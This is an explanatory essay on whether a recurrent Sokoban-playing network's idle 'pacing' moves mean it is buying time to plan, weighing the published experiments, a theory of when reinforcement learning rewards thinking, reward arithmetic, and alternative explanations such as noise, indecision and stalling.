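# Do idle actions show that an agent is thinking? Interpreting "buying time" behaviour in trained agents

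## The Sokoban agent that walks in circles before it starts

A *non-progressive action* is one that brings an agent no closer to completing its task, such as walking in a circle or standing still. Such actions are unsurprising in a badly trained agent, but more puzzling in a skilled one that idles for a few steps and then completes its task correctly. Some researchers think such an agent uses the idle steps to work out what to do next, but the behaviour could also come from noise, indecision, or a quirk in how the program starts up. The best-studied case is a small neural network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

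### The game and its levels

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and open floor, with some boxes and an equal number of target squares. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and wins by getting every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free; otherwise nothing moves. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Unless that corner is a target, the result is a *locked level*, one that an earlier move has made impossible to finish. Locking is often less obvious. For example, a box on the wrong target may block another box's route, and the problem may show only many moves later.

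*PACE* (2026), a paper on the timing of agents' decisions, contrasts Sokoban, where a mistake can be permanent, with sliding-tile puzzles, where a player can reverse any mistake. Looking ahead therefore helps in Sokoban, but it is also hard. *SokoBench* (2026), a test of language models on the game, repeats the standard result that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the levels grow. Even on small levels, a conventional search program took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level to find the best solution in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024).

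The levels in these experiments come from Boxoban, a computer-generated collection released with *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019). Each level is a 10×10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outermost squares are always wall, so the player has at most 8×8 squares to move in. The easiest of the three sets, *unfiltered*, is the generator's raw output, with 900,000 levels for training and more for testing. The *medium* set contains only levels that a small network failed to solve in ten attempts. The *hard* set contains 3,332 levels that a larger network, trained on unfiltered and medium levels, failed to solve in ten attempts.

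The small network that picked out the medium levels had no memory, because the researchers reset it at every step. Most measurements of idle behaviour come from these levels, so they are probably biased towards puzzles that can't be solved from a single look at the board.

In the version of Sokoban that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues used, the agent loses 0.1 points at every step, gains 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking a box off a target, and gains 10 for finishing the level. The median solution in the training levels takes 30 steps, and a win of that length earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points. The game stops if the agent has not finished within a set number of steps, between 91 and 120. In their earlier work, Guez and colleagues give the penalty per step as 0.01 points. Each idle step would then have lost their agents a tenth as many points, so results about the penalty for waiting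 do not carry over from one set-up to the other without some care.

### The network and its training

The agent learned to play without demonstrations, by *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error in which a program acts, collects rewards, and adjusts itself to collect more. At every step, the network receives a picture of the board and outputs a probability for each possible move. The rule that turns what the agent has seen into what it does is called its *policy*. The network also estimates the reward still to come. Training makes moves more likely if they turn out better than this estimate and less likely if they turn out worse.

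"Reward still to come" has an exact meaning, called the *return*, in which later rewards count for less than earlier ones:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

Here R₀ is the reward at the present step, R₁ is the reward at the next step, and so on. γ is the *discount factor*, which both teams set to 0.97. Ten points that arrive in 30 steps are worth about 4.0 points now, and ten points that arrive in 36 steps are worth about 3.3. Delay therefore reduces the value of a later reward, in addition to the penalty of 0.1 per step.

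Many programs that play such games well contain a planner. MuZero, for instance, learns a model of the game and searches through possible continuations before it picks a move. The Sokoban network is *model-free*, meaning that its designers gave it neither a simulator of the game nor a search procedure. If it looks ahead at all, training must have produced that ability inside an ordinary neural network.

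Guez and colleagues introduced the design, called DRC, for Deep Repeating ConvLSTM. It is a *recurrent* network, which means it carries activations, called its *hidden state*, from each step to the next. In the DRC, the hidden state has the same layout as the board, with 32 channels for every square. A layer of the network updates a square by combining the picture of the board with the previous hidden state at that square and its immediate neighbours. Every square also receives a summary of the whole board, so information from the far side does not have to travel one square at a time.

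DRC(3,3), the version discussed here, has three such layers and runs through all three of them three times before each move. Each run is called a *tick*. Every move therefore follows nine layers of sequential computation, which also draw on information kept in the hidden state from earlier steps. Even when the agent walks around a pillar without moving any boxes, each step updates the hidden state for three more ticks.

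The network has 1.29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is very small by today's standards. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained it for about 2 billion steps of play, all on unfiltered levels. After training, it solved 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels and 42.8% of the hard ones.

For comparison, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained a ResNet with nine blocks of layers and 3.07 million parameters, more than twice as many as the DRC. It has no memory, so it computes each move from the current board alone. It still plays well, solving 97.9% of the unfiltered test levels and 26.2% of the hard ones. The ResNet is a useful comparison because idling cannot help it think. If it walks in a circle, it returns to the same board and repeats the same calculation. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues conclude that a network without memory cannot pace. It would be safer to conclude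 that it can gain nothing by pacing, since any agent that draws its moves from probabilities may walk in a circle by chance.

### What the agent does

The behaviour is easiest to see in one medium level that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe. The agent first walks down, away from the boxes, then up to one of the targets, then down, up and down again, without touching a box. It then solves the level. It pushes the first box onto its target, moves the second and third into position, pushes those two onto their targets and finishes with the fourth.

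The researchers then ran the same network on the same level, but before the first move they showed it the opening position six extra times, letting the hidden state update each time and ignoring whatever move it chose. This time the agent headed straight for the first box, without first walking in circles, and played exactly the same solution as before.

An extra step of this sort is called a *thinking step*. The experimenter imposes it, the network receives the same observation again, and its chosen action has no effect on the game. The name is convenient, but using it somewhat prejudges what happens inside the network during the step, so the agent's own wandering needs more neutral terms. A *cycle* is a run of steps that starts and ends in the same game state, with the player and all the boxes back where they were. *Pacing* here means moving in cycles without advancing the puzzle, whether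 or not this has a purpose. A program can find and count cycles in a record of play without any theory of what they are for.

Some versions of Sokoban include a *NOOP*, an action that leaves everything where it is. The agent in the case study has only the four moves. It can waste a step by pushing against a box that won't move, or it can walk somewhere and come back. If such an agent had a use for waiting, its waiting would look more or less like pacing.

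The walk and the six thinking steps both give the agent extra ticks before any box has moved. They differ slightly because the walk moves the player, which changes the picture a little at each step, while the picture stays fixed during the thinking steps.

A single level proves little, and the researchers chose this one as an illustration from the first ten levels that the agent solved with or without thinking steps, but faster with them. In another of their published examples, the same six steps led the agent to start with a more distant box and waste time walking back. Pacing is not rare, though. Across the medium validation levels, they recorded 13,702 separate cycles after discarding any that repeated another's states, and most began within the first five steps of a game.

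### From extra steps to "buying time"

Guez and colleagues at DeepMind first studied this agent to find out whether a network without a planner could behave as if it had one. They proposed to judge planning by its effects, including the ability to make good use of extra time. So they forced their trained agents to take up to ten NOOPs at the start of each game, which amounts to imposing thinking steps, and the agents solved more levels. In 2024, researchers began to study the steps that an agent wastes without being forced to.

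In that year FAR.AI, a research organisation that works on AI safety, repeated the DeepMind experiment and published its trained networks and code. The team wanted a small network to study how a trained system might pursue goals through its own reasoning. During this replication, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues noticed the pacing and hypothesised that the agent "paces" to get thinking time.

The popular phrase comes from *Pacing Outside the Box*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, where Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) wrote that the agent paces around "as if 'buying time'". Later in the post, after reporting that most cycles vanish when thinking steps take their place, they dropped the "as if" and wrote that this "confirms that the network uses these cycles to formulate a plan". A large part of the question is whether the experiment justifies the word "confirms".

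The FAR.AI team expanded its paper in 2025, after training simple models to read the agent's intended moves from its hidden state. The team wrote that the agent paces to give its plan enough time to become stable. In an appendix, however, the team acknowledges that some cycles are accidental in a smaller network, DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick per step, and that the accidental share is probably larger there than in DRC(3,3).

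Two further studies examined the internals of networks with the same design. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a separate DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, using a symbolic description of the board instead of a picture, and found plans in its hidden state that steer its moves. Because this is a different agent, their findings concern the design and do not automatically hold for the network in the case study. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) returned to FAR.AI's own network and traced its plan to particular channels. They mention the pauses only in passing and treat the 2024 hypothesis about them as background, citing an earlier finding which indicates that "the policy seeks test-time compute when needed", meaning extra computation while it plays.

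It is still odd that the circling survived training, because the agent gets no reward for thinking. Each step of a circle carries a 0.1-point penalty and delays later rewards, which are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.97, six idle steps at the start reduce the present value of every later reward by about a sixth. The agent trained on unfiltered levels and could solve nearly all of them by the end, so it seems to have had little to gain from delaying. It also had many chances to unlearn the habit. Two billion training steps, at no more than 120 per game, amount to over 16 million games, and in each one an idle step slightly lowered the return unless it was useful in some way.

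## What "buying time" claims, and when training would favour it

Whether training should have removed the circling depends on what the circling does for the agent. "Buying time" is a loose answer, because the phrase runs together three claims:

1. *The change claim*: the agent's hidden state changes while it idles.
2. *The benefit claim*: this change makes the agent's later moves better.
3. *The computation account*: the agent idles because its later moves get better.

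The change claim is close to trivial, because the DRC updates its hidden state at every tick, whatever the agent is doing. The state stays the same only at a fixed point, where another update returns the same numbers. It changes while the agent heads to a box, and usually while the agent wanders around a locked level, so a change during a circle doesn't show that circling is useful.

The benefit claim is more substantial, and it can be false. When Guez and colleagues forced NOOPs on their trained agents, they also tested an LSTM, a simpler recurrent network whose hidden state has no board-like layout. It had the same extra steps to update its state, but they found no improvement in its play. The DRC improved by about 5% on medium levels. This is an average, however, and Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found that thinking steps also cause the agent to fail some levels that it solves without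 them.

Extra time could help the network even if the network doesn't use it to look ahead. A reader of *Pacing Outside the Box* asked Taufeeque and colleagues whether the network might instead use the time to extract more complex features from the board, as a deeper network without memory would. "Buying time to plan" requires both that the extra time helps and that the network uses it to look ahead.

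The computation account does not follow from the change claim and the benefit claim. A driver who stops at a red light and glances at a map will probably choose a better route afterwards, but the driver stopped because of the light. An agent might go back and forth between two boxes because it rates them almost equally. Its hidden state would improve in the meantime, and it would then play well. Both claims would be true of this agent, although it did not idle in order to compute.

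The word "because" can refer to training or to the moment of play, and neither sense implies that the agent intends anything. In the training sense, games with a helpful circle earned more reward than similar games without one, so training kept the habit. In the moment-of-play sense, something in the hidden state marks the plan as unfinished, and the agent idles until that changes. In their 2024 summary, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote cautiously that the agent paces "likely to get more computation". *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, makes the strongest claim about training, that the agent "learned to pace during RL training to get more time". The phrase "when needed", which the team has used elsewhere, concerns the moment of play.

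Either reading can be true without the other. An agent that circled for four steps at the start of every game, easy or hard, might have a habit that raised its average return during training, but it would not be responding to any need. Another agent might circle whenever its plan is unsettled, even though circling never raised its return.

### What an agent shows by leaving a loop

We can learn a little about an agent's internals from its pacing, even before running an experiment. Sokoban is deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same result, and the picture shows the whole position. Suppose an agent has no memory and always plays its top-ranked move. If it walks in a circle back to an earlier position, it repeats the same calculation, as the ResNet does, and plays the same move as before. It then keeps going round until the game times out, so it can never circle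 for a while and then solve the level.

An agent that leaves a loop must therefore either pick its moves partly at random or have changed internally since its last visit.

The internal change need not be an improvement. A network that counted the steps since the start of the game and followed the rule "wander for four steps, then play" would reliably leave its loops with the same plan it had at the beginning. The argument from leaving a loop therefore supports only the change claim. Such a counter would also have trouble with cycles that begin later in the game. According to the slides by Taufeeque and colleagues, the median cycle starts at step 4 but the mean is 8.3, so some cycles must start much later than most.

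Randomness is harder to rule out. In Guez and colleagues' set-up, the agent draws each move at random from the network's probabilities. Training depends on this randomness to make the agent try different moves. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also used an *entropy bonus* (weight 0.01), a small reward in training for keeping the probabilities spread out.

When researchers test a trained agent, they can keep drawing its moves at random or always take the top-ranked one. Guez and colleagues probably kept the randomness, because the memoryless network that selected the medium levels had ten attempts at each. If it had always taken its top-ranked move, it would have played the same game ten times.

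Garriga-Alonso and colleagues do not state whether the agent sampled its moves or took the top-ranked ones when they recorded the cycles, but one of their results gives a hint. When they replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, play afterwards matched the original game for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. If the agent had sampled its moves, two runs would have had to agree on roughly 98% of them to match that often. So the agent either took its top-ranked moves or gave them such high probabilities that sampling would nearly always have picked them.

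That evidence concerns the moves after the cycle, but the cycle itself may begin where two moves have almost equal probabilities, and a random draw could matter a great deal there. A simple test would be to replay the levels with the agent always taking its top-ranked move. If the agent still leaves a cycle, its hidden state must have changed.

### Why an ideal agent would never stop to think

The training reading of the computation account also requires idling to have raised the agent's return. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) worked out conditions under which reinforcement learning would produce "thinking". They define thinking as actions that neither earn reward nor change the world, but lead the agent to act in a way that earns more reward later.

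Hanna and Corrado start from the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. An MDP consists of a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward for each action, and a discount factor γ. They add a set of *thought states*, a set of *thought actions*, and a rule for how a thought action changes the thought state. They call the result a *thought MDP*.

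At each step, the agent observes the state of the world, s, and its own thought state, τ, and picks either an ordinary action or a thought action. An ordinary action changes the world and may earn a reward, but leaves the thought state unchanged. A thought action changes the thought state from τ to some τ′, leaves the world unchanged, and earns no reward. Both take one time step, so both delay all later rewards. The value v(s, τ) is the expected return from that point on under the agent's current policy.

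Hanna and Corrado make three assumptions:

- The same thought action in the same situation always leads to the same next thought state.
- No reward is negative. Otherwise an agent might "think" merely to put off a loss.
- Some positive reward is within reach from every state. Otherwise the agent might have no reason to prefer acting to thinking.

Their first result is that the best possible policy never takes a thought action. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best policy does think in some situation. Thinking earns no reward, so the policy must eventually act, say after k thought actions. The value before thinking is then γᵏ times the value after thinking, and γᵏ is less than one. But thinking does not change the world, so another policy could take the same actions from the earlier thought state and collect the same rewards k steps sooner. That policy would be better, which contradicts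 the assumption that the thinking policy was the best.

An ideal agent has no use for thinking time because it already has the right move for every situation. Real agents start with bad policies, and they can benefit from thinking while those policies improve.

To see how, Hanna and Corrado consider *policy iteration*, a procedure that repeats two operations. It works out the value of the present policy in every state, and then it changes the policy so that, in each state, the agent takes whichever action looks best according to those values. Most model-free methods, including the one behind the Sokoban agent, are rough versions of this procedure. The expected return from each kind of action is:

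ordinary action: r + γ v(s′, τ)

thought action: γ v(s, τ′)

Here r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state of the world (where the next state is uncertain, one takes the average). Suppose that the present policy takes an ordinary action, and that the improvement step replaces it with a thought action. The thought action must then look better than every ordinary action, including the present one, whose expected return is simply v(s, τ). Therefore:

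v(s, τ) < γ v(s, τ′) < v(s, τ′)

The central theorem is that policy improvement selects a thought action only if it leads to a thought state of higher value. With a discount factor of 0.97, the new thought state must be worth at least 3.1% more than the old one. If the procedure selects several thought actions in a row, each must lead to a better thought state than the last. The theorem also implies that the agent should stop thinking and act as soon as another step of thinking would add less value than the delay removes.

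The smallest example has ten states in a row, with a reward at the right-hand end, two thought states and a discount factor of 0.9. At the start, the agent walks left in one thought state and right in the other. After one round of policy iteration, an agent in the left-walking thought state first switches to the other and then walks right. Switching delays the reward by one step, which reduces its value by a tenth, but walking left would earn nothing.

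After four rounds, the agent walks right without switching if it is close to the reward, but still switches first if it is far away. The direct route becomes attractive near the reward first, then at positions farther away. After ten rounds, the agent never switches. Thinking was useful only for reaching good behaviour that the policy already contained, and further training copied that behaviour to where the agent needed it.

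Training therefore favours a thought action only if the policy behaves better in some thought states than in others. Hanna and Corrado reach a similar conclusion for agents that learn from samples of experience. Such an agent has to take thought actions by chance before it can learn to think. In a simple case where only reaching a goal is rewarded, thinking makes the goal easier to find if the chance of taking the thought action, multiplied by the chance of success afterwards, exceeds the chance of success without it.

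They also tried the idea in a simulated 5×5 grid. The agent could move, or output the letters A, B or C, which had no effect on the grid. They first trained a network to imitate a player that would output A and walk to the bottom right corner, or output B and walk to the top left. Then they rewarded the network for a new task, visiting the bottom right corner and then the top left. The pre-trained network learned much faster with the letters than without them. One trained agent output A, walked to the first corner, output B and walked to the second. Networks without the pre-training never learned the task, with or without letters.

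The most interesting result for Sokoban came from the pre-trained network that could not use the letters. It also learned the task, though more slowly, which surprised Hanna and Corrado. It seems that ordinary moves could play the same role as thoughts. The network's choices depended on all its previous actions, and after two or three moves down in a row it tended to keep going to the bottom right. Ordinary moves can therefore change an agent's internal state, as the computation account supposes pacing does. In the grid, however, the moves triggered a skill the network had already learned rather than giving it time to work out something new.

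### How Sokoban departs from the model

Hanna and Corrado distinguish their subject from the earlier work on the Sokoban network. They write that "thinking" in that work refers to computation inside the policy, whereas they study thinking as an action that the policy selects. If the computation account is right, pacing fits both descriptions, because the agent selects moves that give its policy more time to compute.

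Their model still does not fit Sokoban exactly, because it excludes negative rewards and Sokoban has them. An idle step incurs a penalty of 0.1 points, like any other step, so an improvement step would select it only if 0.97 v(s, τ′) − 0.1 exceeded v(s, τ). The new internal state must then still be worth more than the old one, provided that the old one is worth more than −3.33 points, which is the value of standing still for ever. The theorem therefore still holds for almost any position that an agent is likely to meet, although in a worse one the agent could gain just by putting off a penalty.

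Another difference is that the agent's idle moves affect the world. Pacing moves the player, and only a complete circle restores its position. This difference is fairly minor, since the player can always walk back as long as it has not pushed a box.

The most important difference is that the Sokoban agent does not have to choose between thinking and acting. In a thought MDP, an ordinary action leaves the thought state unchanged, but the DRC gets as much computing time from a useful step towards a box as from a step in a circle. (Hanna and Corrado mention a version of their model in which the agent thinks and acts at the same time, but do not analyse it.) A wasted step is better than a useful one only if the agent has not yet worked out which way is useful, or if the next useful step would commit it to a push that might turn out to be a mistake. If the nearest box is ten steps away and the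 agent will need that box first in any case, it can think on the way.

This also explains, in principle, where the better internal state could come from. The Sokoban network had no pre-training, but its training favoured improving the plan from step to step while walking and pushing. Once the network could do this, its hidden state would often be better after a few extra steps than at the start, and idling could begin to help.

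### How much a circle has to earn

The cost of idling is easy to calculate. Let V be the return that the agent can expect if it plays on at once, and let V′ be what it can expect after n idle steps, measured from the moment it starts to play. The idle steps pay only if:

0.97ⁿ V′ − 0.1 × (1 − 0.97ⁿ) / 0.03 > V

The first term is V′ after the delay. The second is the sum of the n penalties, each discounted according to when it occurs.

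In a hypothetical level with a 30-step solution, the first three boxes reach their targets on moves 8, 15 and 22, and the last on move 30. At the start, the final ten points are worth about 4.1, the four boxes about 2.4 together, and the penalties about −2.0, for a total of roughly 4.5 points. If the agent instead places three boxes but locks the level, it keeps the 2.0 points for those boxes but incurs penalties worth about 3.2 until time runs out, for a total of roughly −1.2.

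If the agent has a 70% chance of solving the level, V is 0.7 × 4.5 − 0.3 × 1.2, or 2.79. A four-step circle reduces later rewards to 88.5% of their value and adds 0.38 points in penalties. To make up for this, V′ must be at least 3.58, which corresponds to about an 84% chance of solving the level. A circle that raised the chance from 70% to 80% would let the agent solve more levels but still lower its return.

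The same calculation for other cases gives these thresholds:

| Chance of solving without idling | Chance needed after 2 idle steps | After 4 idle steps | After 6 idle steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 61% | 68% |
| 70% | 77% | 84% | 92% |
| 90% | 98% | more than 100% | more than 100% |

If the agent already has more than about an 84% chance of solving a level, a four-step circle cannot increase its expected return, even by making success certain, unless it also shortens the solution. In a level the agent would solve anyway, idling increases the return only if, roughly, it saves more steps than it uses.

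The discount accounts for more of this loss than the penalty does. With the smaller penalty of 0.01 points that Guez and colleagues used, the threshold for a four-step circle from 70% would be almost the same, at about 85%. A smaller penalty subtracts fewer points for each idle step, but it also makes the later rewards larger, so the agent loses more by delaying them.

Idling on every level would therefore lower the agent's average return. On the medium levels, the agent solves 76.6% without thinking steps and 81.3% with six. If those six steps had reduced its return as much as idle steps do, it would have needed to solve about 99% of such levels to make up the loss. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of idling, because the 76.6% already includes whatever the agent gains from its own pacing, and because thinking steps shorten some solutions. But the gap between 81.3% and 99%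 is very large.

Suppose instead that the agent circles for four steps only when a level looks risky. Circling gains about 4.8 points if it turns a locked level into a solved one, and loses about 0.9 if the agent would have solved the level anyway. The habit then raises the average score as long as it rescues at least one in six of the levels on which the agent uses it. So the training reading of the computation account is plausible only if the agent is reasonably selective about when to idle.

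Taufeeque and colleagues point out that hasty play may be "bounded-rational", meaning a good policy for an agent with limited abilities. An agent that rushes makes some levels unsolvable but finishes the others sooner, and it may earn more on average than a more careful one.

None of this requires the agent to calculate whether waiting is worth the penalty. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the channels which hold the network's plan do not encode the 0.1-point penalty or the plan's length. The network tends to choose the shorter of two routes because, as both grow in the hidden state, the shorter one connects the box to its target first. The network's separate estimate of future reward does depend on the plan's length, and they think it probably counts the squares along the route. But in the plan itself, they found no comparison between the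 penalty for waiting and its benefit. If the agent idles at the right times, training may have given it a rule of thumb that approximates the calculation.

### How the benefit changed during training

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested saved copies of the network from different stages of training. They measured the benefit of thinking steps as the share of levels solved with eight of them minus the share solved with none. A clear benefit had appeared by 70 million steps of play, less than 4% of the way through training. It then kept growing on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones.

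The early appearance of the benefit fits the theory, since idling can't be worthwhile until extra computation is useful. The later pattern also resembles the ten-state example, where thinking disappeared first from the states with an easy route to the reward. The resemblance is loose, because the example tracks how often the agent chooses to think, while the Sokoban curves track how much it gains when the experimenters give it free thinking time.

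Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that training reinforces the effect of thinking time for harder levels and discourages it for easier ones. This can be true only indirectly, because the network trained only on unfiltered levels, a few of which are difficult. After 100 million steps of play, it already solved 95.4% of the unfiltered test levels, well above the 84% at which a four-step circle stops being worthwhile in the illustration. A habit of idling on every level would therefore have lowered the agent's return for most of training. Any reward for idling must have come from a minority of difficult levels, or from levels where a short wait led to a much shorter solution.

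Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also speculate about the cause of the decline on medium levels. They suggest that as training continues, the network gets better at playing without extra thought, so it needs to think on fewer levels, and that it also gets better at pacing when it needs time to think. If it already takes that time, free thinking steps help less.

One half of this explanation could account for the decline by itself. On medium levels, the network's success rate without thinking steps rose from 47.9% after 100 million steps to 76.6% at the end of training. This improvement would leave fewer failures for thinking steps to repair, even if the agent had never learned to pace at useful moments. On hard levels, the benefit of thinking steps may have grown because the early network was too weak to solve those levels however long it had.

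Counting cycles in the saved copies of the network would help to distinguish two explanations for the declining benefit of free thinking steps. If pacing gradually replaced those steps, the agent should have paced more on the medium levels that still required thought as the benefit declined. If the levels merely became easier for the agent, pacing should have declined too.

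## Other explanations of idle actions

Counting cycles this way would be informative only if most of them had the same cause. An agent can return to an earlier position for many reasons, some unrelated to needing time.

### What counts as a cycle

The FAR.AI team counted a cycle whenever play returned to an earlier game state. Every cycle wastes steps, because the agent could skip it and finish sooner, but it may not be pacing. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), another version of the FAR.AI paper, describes pacing as returning to the same location without touching a box. The team's count also includes cycles in which an agent pushes a box to the right, walks around it and pushes it back. Steps can also be wasted without repeating a state, and so go uncounted, as when an agent sets off the wrong way and then reaches its box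 by a roundabout route.

Overlapping cycles are another complication. If the agent steps from square A to square B and back, twice, its path, A–B–A–B–A, contains three cycles that start and end at A and one that starts and ends at B. Taufeeque and colleagues merged overlapping cycles, which leaves a single four-step cycle in this example. In an appendix, they describe the rule as removing cycles that visit the same states as another cycle. Both rules give the same result here, but they could give different results if the agent stepped to one side and back, then to the other side and back.

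The merging partly accounts for how rarely one cycle follows another. The team reports that after 98.8% of N-step cycles, the next N steps contain no cycle, as one would expect if the agent had finished thinking. But merging counts a long spell of walking back and forth as one cycle, which by definition ends only when the spell does.

The frequency of pacing is also hard to estimate. If the team recorded all 50,000 levels in the medium validation set, the 13,702 merged cycles amount to roughly one for every four levels.

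Most of the cycles begin within the first five steps, whereas a mixture of unrelated events should be spread fairly evenly through the game. The counting rule therefore can't be the whole explanation.

### Noise

An agent that samples its moves will sometimes play a bad one even when it gives a good one a higher probability. The entropy bonus encouraged this in training. On this account, the agent moves in a circle because it sampled a bad move by chance and then corrected it.

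We can estimate how much noise the bonus should produce. The entropy of a set of probabilities is H = −Σ p log p, which is highest when all moves are equally likely. Suppose that training finds the probabilities that maximise the expected return plus 0.01 × H in a given position. For any two moves a and b, the result is:

p(a) / p(b) = exp[(Q(a) − Q(b)) / 0.01]

Here Q(a) is the expected return after move a. If move a is better than move b by 0.01 points, the agent plays it about 2.7 times as often. The ratio is about 150 for a difference of 0.05 points and about 22,000 for 0.1 points.

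In the hypothetical 30-step level used earlier, an agent that steps away and straight back loses about 0.46 points. An ideally trained agent would almost never do this by chance, because the entropy bonus produces visible randomness only where moves are almost equal in value.

A real network has to use the same parameters for millions of positions, and in an unfamiliar one it may give similar probabilities to moves of very different value. A few more ticks might then sharpen the probabilities. In that case the idle move would be random, but the randomness would come from unfinished computation, so it would be hard to distinguish the noise explanation from the computation explanation.

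If idle actions were pure noise, we would expect short cycles scattered through the game. On open floor, an agent that chose every move at random would undo its previous step one time in four. We would also expect cycles in any network trained with the same entropy bonus. The memoryless ResNet had this bonus, but Taufeeque and colleagues write that it almost never performs cycles. This is some evidence against noise, but it is not very strong. A memoryless network that enters a loop may stay there until time runs out, so training would have punished loops much more severely in the ResNet than in the DRC.

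### Wavering between equally good routes

An agent may also go back and forth because two options look about equally good. Taufeeque and colleagues built a small level to study this. It has one box next to a target, and the player can reach the box by two equally good routes. The agent took three steps to the right, returned to the start and went left.

The team then edited the agent's hidden state on the first step using a *probe*, a simple model trained here to predict the agent's route from its activations. When they changed the activations so that the probe predicted "right", the agent went right and stayed on that route. When they did the same for "left", it went left without the detour. Settling the choice on the first step was therefore enough to remove the wasted moves.

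A tie explains why the agent might set off in either direction, but not why it turned back. After three steps to the right, the right-hand route was six steps shorter than the left-hand one. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the agent had to make three moves in a row in the wrong direction. More probably, the hidden state was still changing while the agent walked, and it settled on the left-hand route after the agent had started on the other one.

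In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues describe a mechanism that could produce this. Segments of competing routes inhibit one another in the hidden state, and the more strongly activated segments suppress the rest. According to their conference slides, the network could no longer select a plan when the team disabled the connections between the different directions. The network usually selects the shorter route. Two routes of equal length are more evenly matched, so selecting one may take longer, and the agent has to move at every step in the meantime.

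Described in this way, wavering is a computation, since the agent is comparing routes, but it differs from buying time in what the agent gains. In the toy level, the left-hand route was no better than the right-hand one, and the agent took six steps to make a choice it could have made at random. Its hidden state changed during those steps, but its play got worse. A single level is weak evidence, especially since the network trained only on levels with four boxes.

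Sometimes the agent never settles, and extra time does not help it. Taufeeque and colleagues show another level in which it tries indefinitely to put two boxes onto the same target. They compare this with Sussman's anomaly, a classic problem in planning research, where working on each of two goals separately undoes progress on the other.

If wavering is the main cause of the cycles, the agent should cycle more when its options are more evenly matched, however hard the level is. It should cycle more on an easy level with two equally good routes than on a hard level with only one sensible first move.

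### Circling when there is nothing left to gain

Once a level is locked, the agent can no longer earn the ten points for finishing. It may still earn a point each for putting some of the remaining boxes on targets. After that, it can earn nothing more and loses 0.1 points per step whatever it does. Every way of passing the time then has the same value, as long as the agent doesn't push a box off a target.

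Hanna and Corrado's theory assumes that some reward is always within reach, but situations where none is are common in Sokoban. All moves then have equal value, and the formula in the discussion of noise gives them equal probabilities, so an ideally trained agent would wander at random. If it always took its top-ranked move instead, it might walk the same loop until time ran out. An agent could behave in either way even if it had no use for extra computation.

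Such wandering could distort a count of cycles. Without thinking steps, the agent fails 23.4% of medium levels, and a failed game lasts the full 120 steps. If a solved game takes about 35 steps, roughly half of all recorded steps come from failed games. Not every failure is a locked level, but if a count of idle steps includes failed games, most of those steps could come from games the agent had already lost.

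Locked levels are a much weaker explanation for the cycles at the start of a game. The median cycle begins at step 4, and the agent needs more than six steps on average to put its first box on a target. It can lock a level sooner, but probably not often enough to account for half of the cycles.

Circling on a locked level could reflect either indifference or an incomplete plan. Under the moment-of-play reading of the computation account, the agent idles whenever its plan is incomplete. It can never complete a plan on a locked level, so it would also circle until the end. The network's estimate of future reward could help to distinguish the two cases. With 60 steps left and nothing to gain, the correct estimate is about −2.8 points. An estimate near that value would suggest indifference, while a much higher one would suggest that the network has not detected the lock.

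### Putting off a loss

Idling can also be worthwhile because it delays something bad. A well-known example comes from *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013), which describes a program Murphy wrote to play games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console. The program takes a short recording of a person playing, finds numbers in the console's memory that tend to go up, and treats increases in them as success. It then tests sequences of button presses in a simulated copy of the console and plays those that raise the numbers most.

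The program was very bad at Tetris, a game in which the player fits falling pieces together to clear rows. Placing a piece earns a few points, so the program stacked pieces as fast as it could and never cleared a row. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed pause and left the game paused.

The pause didn't help the program find a better move. But pausing did help the same program in the game Bubble Bobble. On its last life, it stopped the game for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds of playing time, while it searched through random sequences of future moves. When it found a promising one, it resumed the game and killed three monsters in quick succession.

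In Bubble Bobble, pausing did give the program more time to search. Murphy also suggests that a paused game probably counted as modest progress, because some numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising. Pausing may therefore have had a small reward of its own, and the useful search may have been a by-product.

Sokoban gives an agent little reason to stall as the program did in Tetris. Stalling is worthwhile only if the agent faces a loss of more than about 3.3 points, the threshold from the previous section. The largest single penalty in the game is 1 point, for taking a box off a target. No move ends the game in defeat, and the agent can't pause the game.

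An agent that locks a level loses reward it could have earned later, but it gets no immediate penalty for the push. It might still hesitate before a risky push because it expects less reward afterwards. If it then makes the same push anyway, it has only stalled, whereas finding a better push means it used the delay for useful computation.

### Acting to learn or to remember

Some actions that look wasteful make a problem easier to think about. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) found that Tetris players often rotate a falling piece further than necessary, then rotate it back. Turning the piece on the screen is faster than imagining it turned, and it lets the player see where the piece would fit. Players also sometimes slide a piece to the wall and back, apparently to check which column it is in. Kirsh and Maglio call such moves *epistemic actions*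 because they improve what the player knows or can work out, and distinguish them from *pragmatic actions*, which bring the player physically closer to the goal.

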